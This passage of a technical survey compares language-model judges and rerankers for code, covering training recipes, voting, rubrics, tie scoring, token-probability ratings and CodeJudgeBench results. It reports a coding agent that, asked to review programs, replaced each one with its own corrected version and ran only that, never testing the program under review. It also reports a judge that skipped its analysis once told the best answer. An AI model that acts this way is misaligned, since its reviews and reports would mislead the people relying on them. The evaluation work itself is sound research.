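With the same limit of 4,096 tokens, reasoning adds little to the two smaller judges and 8.4 points to the largest. Most of the benefit comes from allowing longer reasoning. The last doubling of the token limit adds 11.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter judge but only 1.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at using long contexts and at techniques such as going back to correct an earlier step.

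#### Negative examples

Removing negative examples lowers the score by 12 to 13 points at every model size. The smallest judge again often fails to finish and gives a readable verdict 73% of the time. At 14 billion parameters almost all verdicts are readable, but accuracy stops improving during training and can even fall. One cause may be that a strong judge produces many correct judgements on easy lists, so training it to imitate them only reinforces what it can already do. Training on every correct judgement gave an average of 51.2%, while using at most five per list gave 67.2%.

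#### The cheaper 14B recipe

The 14-billion-parameter DPO judge costs $7.09 per training step, including the cost of collecting its judgements, and the full recipe costs $36.99 per step. Every judge trained for 781 steps, so the DPO judge costs about $5,500 in total and the full recipe about $28,900, or 5.2 times as much. The next table shows the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter judges on each test set.

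| Test set | Full recipe | DPO | No negative examples | Short analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | 88.0 ± 0.5 | 82.6 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 0.6 | 63.5 ± 0.8 |
| Stronger writing models | 83.7 ± 0.5 | 74.4 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 0.6 | 55.1 ± 0.8 |
| Nearly correct programs | 66.8 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 0.7 | 65.2 ± 0.7 | 44.2 ± 0.8 |
| Adversarial changes | 83.7 ± 0.2 | 71.1 ± 0.3 | 62.0 ± 0.3 | 54.2 ± 0.4 |

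DPO loses 12.6 points on the adversarial programs but matches the full recipe on nearly correct ones. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that on-policy training doesn't help on the latter. However, the full recipe's judge gave no readable verdict on almost 10% of the lists of nearly correct programs, compared with 1% for DPO. When they gave one, the full recipe's judge was right about 74% of the time and DPO's about 68%. If the missing verdicts come from reasoning that ran too long, a higher token limit when using the judge might restore the full recipe's lead.

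The partly on-policy recipe is a poor compromise at this size because it costs 4.4 times as much as DPO and scores only 1.4 points higher. Reasoning was also the most valuable part in a repeat of the experiment with Olmo3-7B, a model from a different family. The full recipe scored 76.1 ± 0.5 in that experiment, and the short analysis scored 57.3 ± 0.6.

### Asking the same judge again

A generative judge can give different answers when run repeatedly on the same input, so a developer can take a majority vote. Voting over eight samples raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Aletheia judge from 80.0% to 83.0% on pairs of programs, and from 73.2% to 75.6% on RunBugRun. These gains are much smaller than those from better training. Judges trained without negative examples still did worse with eight samples than judges trained with the full recipe did with one.

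Voting helps only on pairs where the judge is right more often than not. If the judge picks the right program 60% of the time, a majority vote of three independent samples is right 64.8% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 35.2%. Voting also can't correct an error the judge makes consistently, such as missing B's starting value.

Repeating a request may be more useful for checking false alarms. In Farrag's study, only 2.6% of all verdicts changed when a model received the same request twice, but 17% of rejections of programs labelled correct (28 of 167) became acceptances the second time.

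For ratings, DeepSeek-GRM samples several critiques and adds up their scores. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model to recognise poor critiques, so that their scores can be left out of the total.

### Rubrics the judge writes itself

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for assessing an answer. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a common way for a judge to write its own rubric. The model sees only the task when it writes four to seven questions that it can check separately, and it then uses them to compare the answers. For the example task, "Does it return the right sum when every number is negative?" would expose candidate B's fault, but "Is the code clear and efficient?" would not.

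*RubricRAG* (2026) found that models tend to write sensible but generic rubrics, which help judges less than rubrics that people have written for the specific question. *GenRubric* (2026) adds that when a judge makes up its criteria while scoring, it is hard to check what those criteria leave out.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of criteria on difficult chat pairs. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without criteria and 75.9% with its own, while the weaker Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. When the team kept only criteria that had led GPT-4o to the right answer, the scores were 77.8% and 68.0%. So good criteria help, but this filter can't be used to judge new programs because the right answer isn't known in advance.

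DeepSeek-GRM is trained with rewards based on its final ratings. The model writes criteria, a critique and a rating for each answer, and receives a reward of +1 if the best answer gets the highest rating and −1 otherwise. This makes criteria that lead to correct ratings more common. To get more correct examples in an earlier training stage, Liu and colleagues sometimes told the model which answer was best. The model then skipped the analysis in some of its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

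For code, the closest evidence comes from RM-R1, which writes its own rubrics. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 62.6% on CodeJudgeBench, down from 67.7% for the model it was trained from. The rubrics may not have caused the drop, since RM-R1's training changed much else.

### What current models find and miss

Reasoning can find bugs that tests miss. In Farrag's November 2026 study, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for the greatest common divisor after tracing the inputs 35 and 21 to a call with 14 and 21 that repeated itself forever. Its proposed fix passed the tests. Models also spotted many of the defects that Farrag later confirmed in programs labelled correct. In one round of checks on rejected programs, 39 turned out to be faulty, and a model's explanation had already named the defect in 29 of them. Farrag also used other language models to check the explanations given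 for rejecting programs with a known bug, and they judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified it.

A judge's written reasoning can also sound right but be wrong. For example, a judge might say that candidate B keeps the best sum so far and conclude that it returns −1 for −3, −1, −2, which is true of A but not of B. None of these studies measures how often judges invent a program's behaviour in this way, but there are signs of related errors. When models proposed fixes for programs that still counted as correct after Farrag's checks, 28.9% of the fixes introduced a fault that made the program fail the tests or not run.

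The models rejected correct programs more often when asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. On the corrected labels, the rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%, while they accepted about 1% of buggy programs under either prompt. The models could reason privately in both cases, so the difference reflects the request and doesn't measure the value of reasoning. Asking for a fix may itself suggest that something is wrong. Stronger models were less affected. On the labels before the last corrections, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs under the longer prompt, and Haiku rejected 18.6%.

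The ability to run code didn't prevent mistakes either. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so it never tested the program under review.

Claims in the text around the code also affect judges' answers. Venkatkrishna and colleagues added a false statement that the correct program was wrong and recorded how untrained reasoning models changed their answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 86% of the changes were to a wrong answer, compared with 60% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These are shares of the changed answers, so they don't show which model changed its answers more often.

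Low error rates on short functions don't carry over to every kind of review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of wrong items and rejected 7.8% of correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% and rejected 58.4%. Opus rejected wrong items 15 percentage points more often than correct ones. For GPT-6 Astra the difference was only 1 point, which is close to guessing. GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the six models in Farrag's study, accepted 90.5% of the wrong items.

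## Text ratings, ties and token probabilities

Written ratings are usually whole numbers, so they can hide small differences between programs. If a judge estimates the quality of candidate A at 8.2 out of 10 and candidate B at 7.9, both get an 8.

Rounding can cause many ties even when the judge's unrounded estimates are always in the right order. If the two estimates in a pair differ by *d* points, where *d* is less than 1, and are equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, both round to the same number with probability 1 − *d*. For *d* = 0.3, 70% of pairs end in a tie.

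Ties also become more common when a judge uses only part of the scale. If all ten ratings are equally common, two unrelated programs get the same rating 10% of the time. If the judge gives 30% of programs a 7, 40% an 8 and 30% a 9, they tie 34% of the time (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²). Two attempts at the same task are usually more alike than two unrelated programs, so they probably tie even more often.

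### How to count a tie

Let *t* be the share of pairs that a judge ties and *a* its accuracy on the rest. If a tie counts as an error, the result is the strict accuracy,

(1 − *t*)*a*.

If a tie earns half a point, the accuracy is

(1 − *t*)*a* + *t*/2.

With *t* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, the same judge gets 40% under the first rule and 65% under the second. A judge with a strict accuracy below 50% can therefore still do better than a coin toss on the pairs it decides.

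Half credit for a tie matches what a developer would get on average by choosing at random between the tied programs, so it is the better guide to best-of-N selection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, a results page for the general-purpose test set of the same name, has a version of this scoring for longer lists. Its possible results include 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which suggests that two, three or four tied answers share one point. Only about 2% of its rows are ties.

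Half credit has a drawback too, because a judge that never ties and is right 65% of the time would also score 65%. The judge with many ties may be more useful, since a developer can run extra tests on the tied pairs and rely on 80% accuracy for the others. In reinforcement learning, ties do more harm than either rule suggests. If every program in a GRPO group gets an 8, every reward equals the group's average, so the group has no effect on training. Publishing *t* and *a* separately is more informative than combining them into one score.

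Unreadable outputs, such as an analysis that ends without a rating, have the same effect on strict accuracy as ties. Half credit is harder to justify for unreadable outputs than for ties, since it rewards a judge for failing to answer.

### Text scores on Themis-CodeRewardBench

Some generative judges score below 50% on Themis-CodeRewardBench. LMUnit-72B, which checks answers against short criteria written in plain language, gets 27.89%. R3-8B, which reasons about a rubric before it gives a score, gets 43.23%, and the 14-billion-parameter version gets 45.41%. Paul and colleagues attribute such results partly to the low resolution of text scores.

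The tie formula gives an idea of how large that effect could be. Suppose that ties and unreadable outputs counted as errors, and that LMUnit was right at least half the time on the pairs it decided. Then

*t* = 1 − 0.2789/*a*,

with *a* between 0.5 and 1. LMUnit would have left between 44% and 72% of the pairs undecided, and half credit would raise its accuracy to between 50% and 64%. For R3-8B, the same assumptions give 14% to 57% undecided and an accuracy of 50% to 72%.

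LMUnit's low score on memory efficiency is much more likely to come from ties or unreadable outputs than from wrong choices. Its 6.92% corresponds to 20 of the 289 pairs. If it had decided every pair, it would have preferred the worse program in the other 269, which a judge could do only by noticing the difference almost every time and getting it backwards. The scores don't show how many pairs were ties and how many were unreadable.

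The next table shows preference accuracy (%) on the correctness subsets, and the range of undecided pairs that the same assumptions imply for LMUnit. The last column is for Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle (Nemotron-GenRM), a generative judge from a family that uses token probabilities.

| Subset | LMUnit-72B | LMUnit: implied undecided pairs | R3-8B | Nemotron-GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPack | 84.2 | 0–16 | 82.8 | 96.3 |
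| DebugEval | 76.4 | 0–24 | 72.8 | 94.8 |
| MDEval | 63.4 | 0–37 | 56.7 | 81.3 |
| MBPP+Fix (Hard) | 40.5 | 19–59 | 43.2 | 78.4 |
| RunBugRun | 24.3 | 51–76 | 48.2 | 78.0 |
| Commits that fix bugs | 11.6 | 77–88 | 26.6 | 56.6 |

LMUnit does reasonably well on short programs with inserted bugs but leaves at least three quarters of the commit pairs undecided. This is expected from a coarse scale, because a commit may change only a few lines of a long file. Long files could also cause more unreadable outputs.

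Nemotron-GenRM gets 71.67% on the whole test set, 44 points more than LMUnit. With half credit for LMUnit, the gap would shrink to between 8 and 22 points. On the commit pairs, the gap could almost disappear, since LMUnit would get 50% to 56% and Nemotron-GenRM gets 56.6%. A continuous score produces a decision on nearly every pair, but many of the extra decisions may be little better than guesses.

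LMUnit's low score may also depend on how the test read its output. LMUnit's developers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, and other researchers had already noted the benefits of averaging over a judge's token probabilities. If the test had used such an average, exact ties should have been rare. Anyone adding a new generative judge to this comparison should first check how the project's code extracts scores and counts ties.

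### The expected rating

A generative judge assigns a probability to every possible rating before it writes one. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable rating, while the expected rating averages all of them, weighted by probability. LDL-Reward also uses a probability-weighted average for its score, but it needs a custom head trained to produce the probabilities.

| Candidate | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Written rating | Expected rating |
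|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 8 | 7.8 |

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected value of a judge's answer with its most probable answer, using four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of chat answers. The comparison covered ratings of single answers and pairwise judgements, with half credit for ties. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For ratings of single answers, some of the largest gains came in RewardBench's reasoning category, which contains the code pairs. In that category, GPT-4o gained 7.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained 17.1.

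They also tried a 99-point scale as well as the 9-point one. The table gives their RewardBench results for single-answer ratings, in per cent. The rounded expected rating is the nearest whole number, so it can still produce ties.

| Judge | Reading | Ties, 9 points | Ties, 99 points | Accuracy, 9 points | Accuracy, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most probable number | 17 | 20 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
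| GPT-4o | Expected rating, rounded | 16 | 3 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | Expected rating | – | – | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most probable number | 35 | 24 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected rating, rounded | 26 | 7 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected rating | – | – | 79.3 | 79.3 |

A finer scale does little to reduce ties between written ratings. GPT-4o produces ties slightly more often on a 99-point scale than on a 9-point scale, perhaps because it often reuses a few numbers. The finer scale works much better with the expected rating, where it removes most of the ties caused by rounding.

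On pairs whose written 9-point ratings were tied, the expected rating was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the token probabilities contained useful information that the written ratings lost. Counting ties as half correct had given 50% on these pairs. Multiplying the tie rate by the gain in accuracy, breaking the ties should add about 3.7 points for GPT-4o (0.17 × 0.22) and 6.7 for Llama (0.35 × 0.19). The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1. The comparison is approximate because the accuracies are averaged over four categories while the tie rates are computed over pairs, but ties seem to explain most of the difference.

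Wang, Zhang and Choi got a small further gain by lowering the scores of answers that might deserve a much worse rating. They subtracted a measure of how far the probabilities spread below the expected rating, which added 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama on the 9-point scale. This could suit code, where a small probability of a very low rating may reflect a suspected bug, but they didn't test it on code separately.

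Computing an expected rating requires token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. On a ten-point scale, the expected rating can also be wrong because some tokenizers split 10 into 1 and 0, so the probability of the token 1 includes answers of 10. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

### Averaging several ratings

A developer without access to the probabilities can sample several ratings and average them. For example, ratings of 8, 8 and 9 give 8.33. The average approaches the expected rating as the number of samples grows, but separating similar programs can take many samples. With the probabilities in the example above, A's average over eight ratings would still tie with or fall below B's about a quarter of the time. Each program would need around 42 ratings for the expected gap of 0.3 points to reach twice its standard error.

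Sampling has an advantage when the judge reasons first, because the probabilities at the end of one analysis reflect only that analysis. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 32 written checks for this reason.

Written reasoning can also make the probabilities less informative. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a brief explanation before the rating, the standard deviation of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. After writing an explanation, the judge puts most of the probability on the rating that fits it. Accuracy with the expected rating fell from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama and from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o.

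This is weak evidence against having judges reason about code, because the explanations were short, none of the judges had been trained to reason at length, and much of the test material was chat. For the larger Aletheia judges, long reasoning raised accuracy on code far more than brief explanations lowered it here. A developer can also let a judge reason first and then use the token probabilities that follow.

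### Yes-or-no scores

SWE-RM's score is YES's share of the combined probability of YES and NO. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, the paper behind Nemotron-GenRM's method, use the difference in log probabilities instead:

*r* = ln *P*(Yes) − ln *P*(No).

The two scores always rank programs in the same order, because SWE-RM's score equals σ(*r*). In the earlier example, *r* is 1.10 for A (probabilities 0.60 and 0.20) and 0.41 for B (0.45 and 0.30). The logarithmic version spreads out scores near the ends of the scale. SWE-RM scores of 0.997 and 0.999 both round to 1.00, but their *r* values are 5.8 and 6.9. The wider spacing is useful when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because its probabilities are then often close to 0 or 1.

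In reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), judges receive a task, one answer and a principle such as "code readability", and predict whether the answer satisfies the principle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because people use rating scales differently. One person's 3 may be another's 4, and people find it harder to agree on how concise an answer is than on whether it is concise.

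The labels came from comments that people had written about pairs of answers. A language model extracted principles from each comment, marked them as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and quoted the supporting words. The researchers discarded the partly satisfied ones, 13.8% of the total, and kept a principle only if all three annotators had made a similar point. This left about 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted principles. When three volunteers checked a sample of 126, the majority agreed with the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

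The 70-billion-parameter version of the judge answers Yes or No immediately. Wang, Zeng and colleagues call it a scalar reward model, although it has no added output layer. A 32-billion-parameter version reasons before answering, and the same log-probability difference serves as the reward in its training. The table shows scores, in per cent, for both versions and for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. Each pair in JudgeBench has one objectively right answer and one wrong answer, while PrincipleBench tests whether a judge follows a stated principle such as clarity or relevance.

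| Judge | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding | PrincipleBench, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 66.1 | 71.4 | 88.2 |
| Immediate Yes or No | 70.4 | 81.0 | 94.8 |
| Reasoning, then Yes or No | 77.0 | 90.5 | 87.4 |

Both yes-or-no judges beat Bradley–Terry on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but only the immediate version does so on PrincipleBench. The JudgeBench coding results are fragile because they cover only 42 pairs, and the immediate version's 9.6-point lead over Bradley–Terry comes from four of them. When the team made its filter for similar comments slightly looser or stricter, the immediate version's JudgeBench coding score fell from 81.0% to 69.0% both times, while its RM-Bench code score moved by only half a point.

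The comparison also mixes the effect of how the score is read with the effect of training, because the yes-or-no judges learned from principles and the Bradley–Terry model learned from preferences. A yes-or-no judge trained only on the principle of helpfulness scored 70.4% on RM-Bench code, the same as the version trained on many principles, so the variety of principles doesn't seem to explain the 4.3-point lead over Bradley–Terry there. RM-Bench has only 228 code samples, however, and a lead of that size could partly be chance.

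Reasoning helps on the two tests of correctness and hurts on PrincipleBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn mainly from problems with right answers and so concentrate on correctness even when asked about something else. Nemotron-GenRM's scores on Themis-CodeRewardBench fit this explanation, at 79.3% for correctness and 57.2% for readability. The reasoning version also takes more than 10 seconds per task, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for an immediate answer.

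### Choosing instead of rating

A judge that has to pick the better of two programs can't give them equal scores, but it may pick a different one when their order is reversed, which amounts to a tie. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing the winner avoids most of these ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the model gave brief explanations and had three possible answers (first better, equal, second better).

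Ties lower a judge's accuracy more when it rates a longer list. If the best answer ties with each of three rivals 30% of the time, independently, it avoids all three ties only 34% of the time (0.7³). *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss on long answers, though not on code. In four of its five subsets, the judge must put one good answer above three worse ones, and the fifth contains mathematics pairs. When a judge rates the answers separately, a tie between the good answer and any of the others means the whole example is scored as wrong.

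The table compares rating each answer with selecting the best from the full set. The first three judges were trained for judging, and the others are general models from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy covers all five subsets. Huang and colleagues list invalid outputs only for the trained judges, and those figures cover the four larger lists. All values are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy, rating | Accuracy, selecting | Invalid, rating | Invalid, selecting |
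|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-32B | 37.1 | 51.6 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | 25.6 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 24.3 | 25.1 | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1 | 74.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8 | 73.6 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2 | 69.0 | – | – |

Every judge in the table is more accurate when selecting than when rating, but for different reasons. Huang and colleagues attribute the general models' lower accuracy when rating to identical ratings. In the subset where answers draw on retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69.4% when selecting but only 6.8% when rating, well below the 25% expected from random selection. Breaking its ties at random would probably have recovered part of the difference.

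More basically, the trained judges often fail to give a valid answer. RISE-Judge failed on nearly half of the lists when rating and almost a quarter when selecting. Huang and colleagues think these judges have adapted so closely to comparing two answers that they can no longer follow other instructions. Selene can mostly select from four answers, but Skywork-Critic fails at both tasks, so switching to selection hardly helps it. Expected ratings wouldn't help either if the judge never gets as far as giving a number. Developers should therefore check how often each judge gives a valid answer in the required format before comparing accuracies.

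## Reranking several candidate programs

In 2022, OpenAI's Codex solved about 4% of the test problems in APPS, a collection of contest and interview questions, when it had one attempt at each. With 100 attempts, it wrote at least one correct program for 24% of them. Choosing a correct program whenever there was one could therefore have made the same model up to six times as successful, and several research groups built rerankers to make that choice.

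### Early rerankers

Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, trained a classifier called CodeRanker to predict what would happen if a program ran. They sampled 100 programs for each training task, ran them against tests and recorded whether and how each one failed. The simplest version predicts only "correct" or "wrong". Others separate crashes from wrong outputs, or divide these further into ten kinds of crash or nine kinds of wrong output. In every version, the score is the probability of "correct", so CodeRanker is a pointwise judge with a custom head. Training on the kind of failure helped, as the correct-or-wrong version ranked programs worst, especially those written by small models.

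The table shows the results, in per cent, for programs written by Codex. The APPS validation problems include only problems that Codex solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Problems | Solved, random candidate | Solved, CodeRanker's choice | Runs without error, random candidate | Runs without error, CodeRanker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS validation | 26.0 | 39.6 | 69.7 | 87.0 |
| APPS test | 3.8 | 4.5 | 59.6 | 73.4 |
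| HumanEval | 26.3 | 32.3 | 77.0 | 86.6 |
| MBPP | 36.4 | 41.8 | 74.8 | 93.2 |

Much of CodeRanker's gain comes from avoiding programs that crash. On MBPP, 49% of the random candidates that ran without error were correct (36.4 / 74.8), compared with 45% of CodeRanker's choices that ran without error. On the APPS test problems, the figure also fell slightly, from 6.4% to 6.1%. On the other two sets, CodeRanker was better than random selection at choosing among programs that ran. Candidate B never crashes, so its fault is of a kind that is harder for CodeRanker to detect.

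Another approach uses the probabilities of the model that wrote the programs and needs no trained judge. The simplest version picks the program with the highest probability given the task. This favours very short programs, including some that contain only a return statement, because each extra token lowers a program's probability. Averaging over the length overcorrects and favours long, repetitive programs.

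Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, added the reverse probability. They put the program first in the prompt and measured how probable the task description was as its continuation. The score is

ln *p*(program | task) + ln *p*(task | program).

Suppose a function that only returns 0 gets −5 for the first term and −40 for the second, while a real solution gets −12 and −25. The trivial function scores higher on the first term, but the real solution has the higher total, −37 against −45. A program can raise the second term by repeating the task in a comment, so the team stripped comments before scoring. They also removed empty, repetitive and crashing programs, so their main results depend on running the code.

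The combined score beat the program's probability alone in 43 of 48 model-dataset pairs when each method used whichever length adjustment suited it better. When Codex wrote 25 programs per HumanEval problem, choosing one at random solved 49.2% of the problems, choosing by length-adjusted program probability solved 60.2%, and choosing by the length-adjusted combined score solved 62.5%. The reverse probability alone reached 61.2%, which is most of the combined score's gain over random choice.

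This method mainly checks whether a program fits the task. Candidate B is a recognisable attempt at finding the largest sum, so the description is probably about as likely after B as after A. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) extends the idea with CodeRSA, which generates a description from every candidate and scores each program against all of them. *Semantic vs Structural Signals* (2026) found that log-probabilities consistently separated reference solutions from altered copies but worked less well on generated code, and that prompted judges were better at recognising whether code did the right thing.

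*LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) trains a verifier to estimate the probability that a program is correct, given the task, the program and its execution result. It multiplies this estimate by the program's generation probability, then adds up the products for all candidates with the same execution result.

For example, suppose B has a generation probability of 0.30 and a verifier score of 0.5, for a product of 0.15. Two correct programs have lower products, 0.12 and 0.09. Both return −1 on the list −3, −1, −2, so LEVER adds their products, and the total of 0.21 beats B's 0.15. This works without LEVER being given the right answer. The addition can also favor a wrong answer, because the products of several programs with B's mistake would be added together too.

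With Codex as the writing model, LEVER solved 68.9% of MBPP problems, compared with 60.2% for a baseline that chose the most probable program that ran without crashing. On school mathematics problems solved by writing Python, LEVER raised the share solved from 72.6% to 84.5%. Ni and colleagues also tried prompting the writing model to act as the verifier, but that did worse than the baseline.

### From judgements to a choice

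The simplest way to choose among candidate programs is to have the judge score each one separately and take the highest score, with a rule for breaking ties. *DOCE* (2024), a study of reranking methods for code, takes the earliest tied candidate in the list, while LEVER chooses among them at random.

A pairwise judge can compare every pair of candidates and count wins, or run a knockout in which the winner of each comparison goes on to the next. With eight candidates, comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons and a knockout takes seven, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A listwise judge sees all eight in one prompt, although long programs may not fit. A judge trained on short lists, such as Aletheia's lists of two to five programs, may also do worse on longer lists.

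These procedures can choose different programs even when the judge's opinions stay the same. Take candidates A and B from the earlier example and add candidate C, which tries every possible run:

```python
def best_run(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    return max(sum(xs[i:j])
               for i in range(n)
               for j in range(i + 1, n + 1))
```

C is correct but slow. A looks better than B because the different starting values stand out when the two are compared. B looks better than C because it is much faster. But C may look better than A because C's correctness is easier to see in that comparison. If the judge gives A a 90% probability of being better than B, B 60% against C, and C 55% against A, the preferences form a cycle.

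| Procedure | Choice |
|---|---|
| Separate text scores of 8, 8 and 7 | A and B tie |
| Separate expected ratings of 8.1, 7.8 and 7.4 | A |
| All pairs, counting wins | Three-way tie |
| All pairs, adding up probabilities | A (1.35, against 0.95 for C and 0.70 for B) |
| Knockout starting with A against B | C |
| Knockout starting with B against C | A |
| Knockout starting with A against C | B |

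In the knockout, whichever program sits out the first round wins, so the draw alone can select the faulty program. Counting wins reveals the cycle as a tie. Adding the probabilities breaks that tie in A's favour because the judge's preference for A over B is much stronger than its preference in the other two pairs. Scoring each program separately can't produce a cycle, since numbers always have a consistent order, but that order may still be wrong. Showing the judge the whole list also produces a single answer, which hides any conflict.

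Random errors can also produce cycles. If three programs have a true order and the judge independently gets each pair right with probability *p*, the probability of a cycle is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 16% for a judge with 80% accuracy and 25% for one that guesses.

More comparisons don't necessarily lead to a better choice. Suppose one of four programs is correct, the judge picks it over a wrong one 80% of the time, and comparisons between wrong programs are decided at random. The correct program wins a knockout with probability 0.8², or 64%. Comparing all six pairs, counting wins and breaking ties at random also gives exactly 64%, but takes six comparisons instead of three. It does rank all the programs, which a knockout doesn't.

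### CodeJudgeBench

CodeJudgeBench tests pairwise judgement on three tasks. In 2,103 pairs, the judge chooses between two programs. In 2,409, it receives a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two repairs. In the other 840, it chooses between two unit tests, one of which has the wrong expected output. Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 recent contest problems and had strong models of the time write the answers, so that the mistakes would be subtle. Each judge receives every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is averaged over the two.

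The 26 judges include reasoning models, models without long reasoning, and scalar reward models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of them.

| Judge | Type | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
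| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No long reasoning | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | No long reasoning, trained to judge | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No long reasoning, trained to judge | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 |

Despite being much smaller, Qwen3-8B beats the two 70-billion-parameter judges by more than 11 points on programs and repairs, but by much less on unit tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Qwen3 is also newer and was trained differently.

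The benchmark also divides pairs into easy, medium and hard, based on how many of the strongest judges got them right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 89.9% on the easy program pairs and 43.2% on the hard ones. The score on hard pairs is below 50% partly because pairs are classed as hard when strong judges tend to get them wrong.

#### Rating or comparing

Jiang and colleagues also had ten reasoning models rate each program separately from 1 to 5. They report that comparing programs in pairs works much better, mainly because about half of the pairs tied when programs were rated separately. The next table shows how much of the advantage remains if a tie counts as half correct. The pairwise scores are averaged over three writing models and the rating scores over all pairs, so small differences between them aren't meaningful.

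| Judge | Rating: correct | Rating: tied | Rating with half credit | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 51.6 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 65.3 |

For Qwen3-14B, the advantage of comparing two programs over rating them separately shrinks from 28 points to 5. When its separate ratings differed, they favoured the correct program 86% of the time. Those pairs were probably easier than average, but the result shows that separate ratings can be reliable when they don't tie. Expected ratings might recover more of the loss, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test them. The remaining 5 to 10 points are the best evidence here that seeing both programs helps a judge find the fault.

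#### Order, authorship and comments

Reversing the order of the two answers changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B did better on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first when judging programs, but second when judging repairs, so assuming that a judge always favors the same position won't correct for order. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

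Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. QwQ-32B judged 88% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs correctly but only 66% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most judges did worse on Gemini's pairs, perhaps because its mistakes were harder to find. But the ranking of the judges also changed, which suggests that style or formatting played some part.

Removing comments from the code lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, while including the writing model's full response raised it to 71.4%. Both changes are small, and some judges did better without comments. Explanations can help a judge follow a program, but they can also mislead it into accepting a wrong one.

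#### Choosing among five

In a further test, the writing model produced five programs per problem, and the judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs and in 42.5% when it wrote them itself. This rule is strict, since a judge that is right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, would prefer a correct program to four incorrect ones only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the judge instead selected the program with the most wins, a correct program could lose a comparison and still be chosen, so these scores underestimate how often the judge would select a correct program in practice.

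AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had similar accuracy on program pairs (72.9% and 72.4%) but scored 29.9% and 37.2% on Gemini's sets of five. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger order bias.

### Superficial edits and misleading labels

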